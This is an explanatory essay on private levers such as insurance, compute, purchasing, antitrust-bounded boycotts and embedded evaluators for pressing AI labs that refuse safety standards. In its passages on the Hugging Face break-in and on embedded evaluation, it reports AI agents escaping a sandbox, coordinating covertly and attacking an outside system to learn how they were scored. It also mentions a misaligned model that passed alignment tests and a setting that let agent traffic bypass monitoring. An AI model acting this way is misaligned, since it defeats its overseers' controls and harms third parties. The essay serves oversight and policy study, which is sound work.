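# How AI developers can press a holdout lab to meet safety standards without new legislation

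## Which labs count as holdouts, and what others can do about them

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In autumn 2026, the heads of several labs called for slower or more closely supervised development, and most of the large American labs signed at least one of two voluntary safety declarations, neither of which carries a penalty. For now, the US will continue to rely on self-regulation by its major AI developers, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

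Companies that accept a safety standard have no power to inspect or fine a rival that refuses it. But they can stop doing certain kinds of business with that rival, and they can try to persuade its insurers, suppliers, customers, staff and financiers to set their own conditions. Below, a lever means any such way of putting pressure on a holdout without new legislation, and the lever holder is the party, often not a lab, that can apply it.

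### The call for a slowdown

The autumn's debate began on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He gave two reasons for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. One was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which he thought had sped up progress drastically since the summer. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that was equally misaligned could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

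By "pacing" he did not mean a halt to training. He meant that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they had done so. The plan has three steps:

1. Each lab gives embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access, a continuing place inside the company, from which they check its safety practices and report incidents.
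2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step, the only one it could take alone. The second needs the rest of the industry. Amodei conceded that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. The idea of a joint slowdown has since prompted an antitrust suit.

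Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all replied in public. Within two days, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the leaders of some of the largest AI companies were joining the call. But supporting a slowdown in general does not commit anyone to a limit or an inspection, and the signals over the following weeks were mixed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Altman said at the end of September that OpenAI would put off its stock market flotation until it could "make confident safety decisions". On the same day, the company unveiled a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent.

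In November, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Anthropic had by then begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei described this and other voluntary measures as first steps towards following the proposed framework before any law required it. The company hoped to formalise these steps over time.

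The sequel also contains the nearest thing to a theory of how one lab can influence another without a law. In what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", a company shows by example that responsible practices are possible, and "market-like forces" then push its competitors to adopt them. He adds that this works best for the company in the lead, but admits that being in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad tradeoff. He argues that Anthropic's example draws others into a race for superintelligence as well as a race for safety, and that if the "top" is itself inadequate, the safety race does not make up for the superintelligence race. This objection is strong against a lab that stays at the frontier to set an example, but weaker against pressure from other parties, such as insurers, who can refuse cover without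 training a more capable model.

### Two declarations and two lists of signers

On 29 September, between the two essays, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises the text, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

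1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes what they turn up.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the remedies.

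This is a sensible enough description of good practice, but a weak standard for one company to hold another to. Stan (2026) points out in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign* that the Accord sets no penalties and no timeline. It also names no auditors and has no legal force, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". The signers did agree to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so a more exact text may follow.

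Some of this vagueness was probably needed to get companies to agree. Stan relays reports by Semafor and Politico that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, conceived the Accord and circulated the draft, and quotes him calling it a start that "the whole industry could come to". Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the others agreed on the text, but neither company signed.

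Six weeks later Microsoft did sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron of France convened on 9 November and which both governments and companies signed. In the full text, reproduced in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, to build ways of shutting a model down, including during training and internal use, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Anthropic, OpenAI and the French lab Mistral also signed. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). The Paris Call contains no shared risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth.

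Published lists of the Paris Call's signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies and notes that the statement remains open to new endorsements. Government.nl lists nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but only nine companies, omitting the Japanese firm Sakana AI. The texts differ too. The Dutch version and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version does not. These discrepancies are small, but a cloud company that wanted to make "signatory of the Paris Call" a condition of service would have to specify which text and which list it meant.

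### Who is a holdout

The two lists of signatories don't support the idea that holdouts are a type of company. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both declarations. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed only the Accord, Microsoft signed only the Paris Call, and Amazon signed neither. By this measure, Microsoft would have counted as a holdout in October and Google in November.

A holdout is therefore a lab that refuses a standard, or accepts it and then breaks it, so calling a lab a holdout requires naming the standard. Amodei's first step would divide labs in yet another way, because a lab could satisfy the third layer of the Accord by hiring an outside auditor for an occasional assessment, and still refuse evaluators the continuing, employee-like access that he proposes. A compliant developer is a lab that has accepted a named standard and can show that it meets it. A signer that keeps its promises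 but cannot prove it falls between the two. The Accord leaves its signers in this position because it names no auditors and sets no deadline.

Labs that openly refuse to sign and labs that sign and then break their word need different approaches. Nobody disputes the facts about an open refuser, so the task is to make joining more attractive than staying out. A lab that breaks its word has already conceded that the standard is reasonable, so the dispute is about what happened inside the company and who is in a position to know. A lab outside the jurisdiction is even harder to press. Its home government may forbid it to admit foreign evaluators, or nobody may have invited it to sign. Whether or not it counts as a holdout, American customers and insurers may matter little to it, while imported chips may matter a great deal. Amodei leaves this case mainly to governments, through talks with China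 and continued export controls.

A lever holder can't tell whether a lab's practices are safe just from whether it signed. A company may refuse because it objects to the wording, follows a stricter policy of its own, or does not want to stand beside a particular politician. Microsoft's two decisions within six weeks are hard to explain as a judgment about safety in general. Signers can have safety problems too. Mascellino notes that three of the Accord's signers, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside their test environments. Basu recounts that on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

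### Why one lab's restraint does little

If Anthropic alone slowed down, its own models would presumably pose less danger, but its rivals' models would be as dangerous as before, and the rivals would gain customers and perhaps the technical lead. Economists call this a collective action problem, because the lab that slows down bears most of the burden while everyone shares the benefit of lower risk, including the labs that carried on.

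Suppose two labs can each slow down or race, and score the outcomes with invented points. If both slow down, each gets 3 points, because the danger falls and neither falls behind. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each lab gains a point by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2 points instead of 3. If those with leverage over the labs impose a penalty of more than 1 point for racing, slowing down becomes the better choice whatever the rival does.

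The labs' situation may be less grim than this, because a lab that races alone is also exposed to the danger it creates. Racing alone may be worth only 2.5 points to it. In that case, a lab does best by matching its rival, slowing if the rival slows and racing if the rival races. Labs in this position need assurance more than punishment, because each would hold back if it could see the others doing so. Embedded evaluators suit this case well, and Amodei presents them as the key to making any pacing commitment verifiable.

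Public statements do not show whether labs need only assurance that others will slow down too, or need pressure to slow down at all. A lab that wants a joint slowdown will say it would slow if others did, but so will a lab that plans to let the others slow first. Most labs may need only assurance while one or two need pressure, in which case verification should come first and pressure should be used only on labs that still hold out.

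### The levers and how to judge them

Seven levers could supply that pressure.

| Lever | Who holds it | What the holder withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Insurers and reinsurers | Cover for losses that AI causes |
| Computing supply | Cloud companies and chip makers | Data-centre capacity and processors |
| Model access | Compliant developers | Use of their own models |
| Purchasing | Companies and public agencies | Contracts, and the revenue from them |
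| App distribution | Operators of app stores | A place in the store |
| Labour | Employees and job candidates | Their work |
| Finance | Investors and lenders | Capital, or good terms for it |

Model access is the only means of pressure that compliant developers fully control. For most of the others, they have to persuade someone else, whose interests may be quite different. Nvidia, for example, signed the Accord and sells the chips many labs depend on, but the four layers cover the conduct of companies that train and deploy frontier models and do not oblige Nvidia to refuse a customer.

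The same four questions apply to every form of pressure. The first is whether the holdout depends on the thing withheld. Removal from an app store would hurt a lab that relies on phone subscriptions for revenue but would barely affect one that sells to businesses through a programming interface. The second is whether losing the thing withheld would affect the conduct at issue. Lost sales slow the training of a dangerous model only if sales were paying for the training.

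Refusing to deal with a holdout puts less pressure on it if it can find a substitute. If one cloud company turns a lab away and another accepts it, the lab has only suffered a delay and perhaps a higher price. A lab with its own data centres may be barely affected. Closing off the substitutes usually requires several organisations with leverage to act, and an agreement among them is much riskier under antitrust law than a decision that each makes alone.

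Time to effect, the delay between applying a lever and its changing what the holdout can do, also matters. Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months, counted from September 2026, ends between March and September 2027. It is one executive's worry and could easily be wrong, but it gives a rough measure. A contract term that takes effect at the next annual renewal might arrive just in time, but one that depends on a new certification scheme, with auditors still to train, probably would not.

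Finally, a lever's credibility depends on what using it would cost the holder. A supplier that refuses a large customer loses the revenue and may face a lawsuit. Everyone shares the gain in safety, so the collective action problem returns, with each lever holder preferring that another refuse. Levers are most credible where refusal already serves the holder's own interest, as when an insurer declines a risk that it cannot price. But self-interest can also undermine a lever. Google trains frontier models, sells cloud computing and runs an app store, so turning away a rival lab would cost it some revenue but might win it some of the rival's customers. A court would want to know whether Google refused in order to win those customers.

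## Setting a safety standard and showing that a lab does not meet it

A company can usually refuse to sign a contract with a lab without giving a reason, but once it has signed, it needs grounds to act against the lab. An insurer that refuses a claim, a cloud company that suspends service or a lender that calls in a loan may have to convince a judge that the contract allowed it. The word "unsafe" alone doesn't give the judge a test to apply. Experts disagree about how dangerous the leading models are, and a lab in a dispute could easily find some who think its practices are sound.

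A safety standard should be as precise and easy to check as the subject allows, like a borrower's promise to keep debt below a fixed multiple of earnings. Both sides can calculate whether the borrower has kept that promise, which makes it much easier to enforce than a loose term. Many loan agreements let the lender act on a "material adverse change" in the borrower's business, but lenders seldom rely on this because they can't predict whether a court will agree.

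With a written test, the lab also knows what it would have to do to end the pressure. The test limits the discretion of a lever holder that competes with the lab, which is one reason antitrust law is more lenient toward standards with objective criteria.

### From a vague promise to a checkable clause

A friendly consultant could satisfy the White House Accord's promise of an independent outside assessment with a two-day visit and an unpublished letter. A cloud company or an insurer could turn the same promise into something like the following clause, in which the numbers are only illustrative:

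1. The clause applies to any company that has, in the past 12 months, built a general-purpose model scoring within a stated distance of the leader on a named capability index. It covers all the company's models, including those it uses only internally.
2. Every three months, an assessor from an agreed list tests whether the company's monitoring catches harmful acts by its own AI agents, whether those agents can get round their permissions, and whether models in training show signs of deceiving their developers.
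3. The assessor has the same access as the company's senior risk staff. If the company refuses a request, it gives its reasons in writing.
4. The assessor owns no stake in the company, does no other significant business with it and takes no payment that depends on the result.
5. The assessor publishes a report within 30 days. The company may remove trade secrets, security details and personal data, but it may not remove a finding because it is unfavourable. The assessor states whether the removals affect the conclusions.
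6. The company fails if no report appears on time, or if it leaves a serious weakness uncorrected for 30 days. If one of its models breaks into an outside system, a new assessment starts within 14 days.
7. The company may appeal to three experts. Each side picks one, those two pick the third, and the panel rules within 21 days. Until then the supplier may refuse new business but may not cut off existing service.
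8. A company that has failed regains its full rights when an assessor on the list confirms the correction.

Much of the substance comes from *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), which recommends those three areas of testing, access comparable to that of internal staff, and detailed public reports at least quarterly. The rules on independence follow the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. A commercial contract would have to add the time limits, the appeal and the route back.

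It is hard to decide which companies the clause should cover. Early AI rules often relied on the computing power used in a model's initial training. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that this measure became less useful as developers put more computing into later training and into running the model. They instead define the frontier as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, and acknowledge that this threshold could also fail if the pace of progress changed. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues for covering companies rather than models, because developers alter their models almost weekly. Companies also sign the contracts, so it makes sense to use capability to decide which companies fall under the clause and then cover everything they build.

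The clause names areas of testing and leaves the methods to the assessor, because a dangerous model can pass a fixed test. For example, Charnock and colleagues describe an experimental Anthropic model, "Hacker-Opus", that was strongly inclined to join a simulated attack on Hugging Face, but Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in it. To keep the assessment from becoming vague, the lab can make specific claims for the assessor to confirm or refute, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes. For instance, a single counterexample would refute the claim "Our monitors cover all of our agents' traffic".

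Deciding what counts as a "serious" weakness still takes judgment, but the clause assigns that decision to a known person with a deadline. The clause also can't demand certainty. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth. They consider the third and fourth levels infeasible for now, so a contract that required the fourth would exclude every lab, including those that meet the safety standard. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

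The most useful words in the clause may be "if no report appears on time", because an insurer only has to show that the holdout has not produced the report, which nobody can seriously dispute, and doesn't have to prove that the holdout is dangerous. A careful lab that withholds its report because it objects to the terms would also fail the standard.

### What outsiders can learn about an unwilling lab

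Outside evidence still matters for deciding whether a lab is worth pressing and for checking a lab's claim that it complies. Existing law requires some of this evidence. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Illinois's SB 315 also requires an annual independent audit of compliance, as Charnock and colleagues note, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to outside evaluation. The two state laws apply whether or not a lab has signed a declaration. But a developer largely writes its own framework, so an audit against it may show only that the lab kept commitments it chose itself.

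Developers also publish system cards, which describe a new model and the tests they ran on it. A lender could check a lab's card for contradictions with its framework, but there is often too little to compare. Brundage and colleagues found that companies' claims about how well their safeguards work tended to be vague, and that few were specific enough to verify.

Anyone can buy access to a released model and test it, but some security research breaks the developer's terms of use, so the tester risks a ban or a lawsuit. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described Meta, Mistral and xAI as less consistent than OpenAI and Anthropic in working with outside assessors, and they knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release. But for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models,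 access to their most capable internal models. Google and Meta are both holdouts from the Paris Call, yet they gave METR more access than the Call strictly requires.

Incident reports are harder to interpret. METR (2026) gathered cases in which AI agents overstepped their instructions, using system cards, private reports from companies and its own tests, and examined how far each agent went and what it did to hide its actions. A buyer shouldn't rank labs by such a list, because the lab that searches hardest and reports most will look worst, and a lab that reports nothing may not appear at all. Whistleblowers can partly correct for this, and SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but a contract can't ensure that anyone will come forward. Whistleblowers' evidence is better used as a reason to call for a new assessment than as proof that a lab fails the standard.

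Models that the lab uses only internally are the most hidden from outsiders. Such a model may write the company's code, run its experiments or help train its successor for months before any customer sees it, if one ever does. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise in this period, and that many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. A test of the finished product misses both the period of internal use and the company's monitoring and procedures. Under SB 53, developers send California summaries of their own assessments of the risk from internal use, but insurers and cloud companies have no right to read them.

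### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack that prompted Amodei's September essay began inside a lab, out of public view. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The models got round the restriction and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them.

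Even with OpenAI's cooperation, it was hard to establish what had happened. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days instead of the planned two. Charnock and colleagues write that the investigators couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact almost anything non-public from the investigators' report. An outsider investigating a lab that did not cooperate would have had almost none of this access.

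OpenAI later signed both declarations, neither of which required it to show first that it had corrected the weaknesses behind the attack. A buyer who checked only for a signature would therefore have accepted OpenAI on the same terms as a lab with no such failure. This is a flaw in the buyer's test. It doesn't make OpenAI a holdout, because the company had disclosed the incident and let investigators in. If one serious incident meant automatic expulsion, the next lab to have one would have good reason not to disclose it, so the clause above requires a new assessment after a break-in.

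### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

Embedded evaluators address the problem of internal models most directly, and there was some evidence for them before Amodei's essay. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues report that the tester found a flaw an outsider would have been unlikely to guess. Changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitoring entirely. Anthropic fixed another bug, which had left some agents unmonitored, within 24 hours of hearing about it.

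On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team had six members and that the company could not veto their conclusions. Three weeks later, the evaluators freely published their main conclusions about risk in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and did.

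So a reader of that report has to take METR's word for much of it. Insurers and lenders may accept this, because they routinely rely on accountants whose working papers they never see. A lever holder with a large sum at stake could ask to read the full report under a confidentiality agreement, though it could hardly do so if it also trained frontier models.

OpenAI followed on 16 November by reaching agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them and whether anyone would notice. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics think the arrangement falls well short of that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports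 that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. It also quotes a researcher at another safety group as saying that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

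Under the publication terms, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. But if OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the gap limits its conclusions, according to an Apollo statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This right to disclose refusals is worth copying, and a contract could count a certain number of them as a failure. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but judges that the programme does not keep Altman's promise.

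Neither company clearly meets the standard in the clause above. Anthropic has given broader access but removed much of the evidence, and OpenAI has restricted whom its assessors can talk to. Both still do far better than a lab that admits no assessors.

### Would labs choose lenient auditors?

An auditor that is chosen and paid by the lab it audits has a reason to be lenient if it wants repeat business. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities shopped for the agency that would give them the best rating. Under this arrangement, competition among auditors lowers the quality of audits, though it is supposed to raise it.

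Weil is criticizing a family of proposals in which governments license private verification bodies and developers choose among them. Under Ball's version, developers who opt in would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Connecticut has enacted a pilot with up to five such bodies, and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to retain one. Supporters answer the charge that verifiers would be too lenient by pointing out that the state can revoke a licence. Weil replies that a government able to second-guess the verifiers' technical judgments would have had little need to outsource them. This seems a little too strong, since catching a verifier that passes everyone takes less expertise than doing the verification, but it would still be unwise to rely on licensing alone.

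Weil would rather put insurers in charge of verification, because an insurer that misjudges a lab pays for the mistake. He concedes that this incentive weakens for the largest catastrophes, where the losses would exceed what the insurer could pay.

A third answer, which needs no new law, is for the lever holder rather than the lab to draw up the list of assessors and assign one at random, with the lab paying a fixed fee into a common fund. This removes most of the lab's opportunity to shop around for a lenient assessor. But the assessor may lean towards the lever holder instead, so a cloud company that competes with the lab should let somebody else draw up the list. Brundage and colleagues discuss shared funds and industry levies but recommend no particular model, because there is little evidence about which works. They also estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time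 on assessing the safety of frontier AI, so the list would be short.

The record so far is better than the objection would predict. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models under review had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic invited this scrutiny, however, and a lab that hires an auditor only to keep its insurance will look for a less critical one. Even willing labs choose evaluators whose independence is open to question. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in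 embedded evaluation over five years. Accenture makes money by helping businesses deploy AI, and under the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions an evaluator should have no other significant business with the lab it assesses.

### The nuclear industry's experiment

American nuclear utilities have tried something close to the whole arrangement, with a private standard, peer inspection and backing from an insurer. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, a presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year. Its teams, which include experienced staff on loan from other utilities, visit each plant every year or two, watch people at work and rate the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

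INPO keeps its ratings from the public but discloses them to the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to sit among peers who know it. Those peers had reason to care because another serious accident at any plant might have turned the public against all of them, which is why Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. Utilities also had a financial incentive to do well, since Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer they owned, required INPO membership for cover and considered the ratings when setting premiums.

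INPO's hardest test came at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO had criticised the plant repeatedly during the 1980s, and the company's leaders had done little about it. On 31 March 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO thought the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and in January 1988 its president, Zack Pate, sent the company a severe letter blaming corporate management. Within months the company's president resigned and its chairman brought forward his retirement. New managers reorganised the nuclear operation, and the regulator let the reactors restart in 1989.

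INPO probably could not have removed the executives by itself. Years of private warnings, poor ratings and pressure from peers had not changed the company's leadership while the plant was running. The leadership changed only after the regulator had closed the plant, when the company was losing money every day and needed federal permission to reopen. By then INPO's opinion of the recovery plan mattered a great deal, because the company could hardly expect the regulator to accept a plan that its own industry had rejected. INPO probably also affected how deep the changes went, since it directed attention away from the sleeping operators and towards the executives.

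The insurer's power also rested partly on federal law. Reactor owners must carry insurance for accident cleanup, so losing cover would have threatened a plant's licence as well as its finances. As Weil notes, the Price-Anderson Act also makes every reactor owner contribute after a serious accident at any plant, which gives each owner a direct financial stake in how careful the others are. The regulator also has at least two resident inspectors at each plant today, according to Charnock and colleagues.

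AI labs have no regulator that can close them in this way. The nearest private equivalent to the shutdown order is probably a supplier cutting off a lab's computing capacity. A joint inspectorate would also be harder to build for AI labs than for the utilities of the 1980s. Most of those utilities were regional monopolies, so they lost little by opening their plants to one another's engineers. AI labs compete for the same customers, and antitrust law covers agreements among them about who may do business with whom.

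## What antitrust law says about refusing to deal with a rival

In the United States, the main law on such agreements is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which outlaws contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". A court first asks whether two or more independent companies agreed on something. Section 1 does not apply without an agreement, however badly the conduct hurt a rival. If there was an agreement, the court then asks whether it restrains trade unreasonably, since nearly every contract restrains trade a little.

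Under the per se rule, courts condemn some types of agreement without hearing any justification, because those types almost always harm competition. The rule normally covers agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. A lower risk of catastrophe is not obviously a benefit to competition, and this is the main difficulty for AI labs that want to act together.

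The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private parties can all bring antitrust cases (Felstead 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). So even if the federal administration favoured a boycott, the holdout could still sue over it, and would collect three times its loss if it won.

### A company's freedom to refuse on its own

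A company acting alone may usually refuse to sell to any customer. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the government prosecuted a soap maker that refused to supply retailers who sold below its suggested prices. The Supreme Court held that a trader who is not trying to build a monopoly may choose its customers, and may announce in advance when it will refuse to sell. By the same reasoning, a lab could announce that it won't sell model access to developers that refuse embedded evaluators, and then close their accounts.

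This freedom covers announcing a policy and acting on it, but not recruiting others to enforce it. The drug maker Parke, Davis lost its protection in 1960 because it had used its wholesalers to cut off discounting retailers and had obtained retailers' promises to stop advertising the discounts. If a rival accepts a lab's condition, the two labs also end up with an agreement. A court would probably judge an agreement on outside audits under the rule of reason, but a condition that the rival train no larger model would produce an agreement between competitors to limit output.

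Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which forbids monopolisation, also restricts companies acting alone, but only those with monopoly power or a good chance of getting it. American courts seldom find monopoly power in a company with less than half of its market. Even a monopolist has no general duty to help its rivals. The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and for years had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It ended the arrangement and then refused to sell lift tickets to its rival, even at full retail price. The rival's market share fell from about 20% to 11% over four years. The Supreme Court upheld a jury's verdict against the larger company, which had given up profitable sales and had no convincing business reason for doing so.

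The Supreme Court has since read *Aspen Skiing* narrowly. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), it rejected a claim that Verizon had given rival telephone companies poor access to its local network, and it placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability under section 2. Verizon had sold that access only because telecommunications law required it to.

Several labs compete at the frontier, so Colgate probably protects a single lab that closes a rival's account. A chip maker with a dominant share should be more careful, especially if it has supplied the holdout profitably for years and can't explain why it stopped. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) notes that the Justice Department was reportedly investigating Nvidia over alleged monopolistic practices.

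### Acting alike without agreeing

If one lab refuses to deal with a holdout and a second lab then does the same, the two have not necessarily agreed to do so. MLex (2026) gives the standard example of two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road that raise their prices to the same level at almost the same time. They break the Sherman Act if they colluded, but not if each only watched the other's sign. The Supreme Court said in *Brooke Group* (1993), a case about cigarette prices, that such tacit coordination is "not in itself unlawful".

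*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) makes it harder to begin a lawsuit over parallel conduct. Telephone subscribers alleged that the regional phone companies had agreed not to enter one another's territories, and pointed out that none had done so. The Court dismissed the complaint because each company could have had its own reasons for staying in its own territory. A plaintiff has to allege facts that suggest an agreement, not just parallel conduct.

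Such facts don't have to include a signed document. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a Texas cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as addressees, and asked each to impose minimum ticket prices and bar its films from double features. The distributors all made substantially the same radical change. Even without evidence of direct talks between them, the Supreme Court upheld a finding that they had agreed with one another, reasoning that each knew the plan needed the others and went along with it.

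This makes conditional offers risky. In 2006, the FTC acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, because its chief executive had used a call with investors to offer its only rival a truce in their price war. The rival had not accepted, but the FTC treated the invitation itself as an unfair method of competition. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) includes a statement from Anthropic that it would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so too. The statement has the same conditional form as Valassis's offer but a very different purpose. *Buist v. Anthropic*, the suit over the slowdown, may show whether judges care about that difference.

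A lab has a stronger legal position if it can show that it would have refused to sell to the holdout even if every other lab had kept selling to it. A dated internal memo giving the lab's own reasons would help, as would a policy that doesn't mention what rivals do.

### When companies refuse together

A group boycott is an agreement among companies not to deal with a target. The boycott that most uncomfortably resembles a private safety regime was the subject of the U.S. Supreme Court case *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941). Makers of women's clothes had combined against what they called "style piracy", the sale of cheaper copies of their designs. No patent or copyright protected the designs. The Guild's 176 members sold more than 60% of the dresses in the upper price range, and they refused to supply any shop that stocked copies. About 12,000 retailers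 signed up to the scheme, over half of them only because the Guild threatened to cut them off.

To enforce the scheme, the Guild sent "shoppers" to inspect stores, set up trial and appeal tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy, audited its members' books and fined those who sold to a blacklisted shop. The Court called the Guild "an extra-governmental agency" and refused to consider evidence that the scheme protected workers and consumers. It added that even if copying designs was unlawful, the manufacturers had no right to combine to suppress it.

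A boycott can be illegal even if the victim is tiny and customers barely notice. Klor's, a San Francisco appliance shop, was next door to a branch of the department store chain Broadway-Hale. Klor's alleged that Broadway-Hale had used its buying power to get ten national manufacturers and their distributors to refuse to supply the shop or to charge it more. The defendants answered that hundreds of other shops sold appliances in the area. Justice Black wrote for the Supreme Court in 1959 that this was no defence, because monopoly can grow by eliminating small businesses one at a time.

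Later cases narrowed the per se rule. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a buying cooperative of about 100 office supply shops had expelled a member without notice, a hearing or an explanation. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to treat the expulsion as automatically illegal, because cooperatives can lower costs and need rules to function. The per se rule would apply only if the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something a competitor needed. The lack of a hearing did not change the analysis. By the same logic, a hearing would not have saved an expulsion that was otherwise illegal per se, so the appeal panel in a safety clause makes the clause fairer without legalizing an otherwise illegal boycott.

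This precedent would matter if the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members share safety information, expelled a member. Its members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Losing access to that information would be a nuisance to a lab that could do its own research. The expulsion would look much more like an illegal boycott if the Forum also controlled something every lab needed, such as a certificate that all insurers required.

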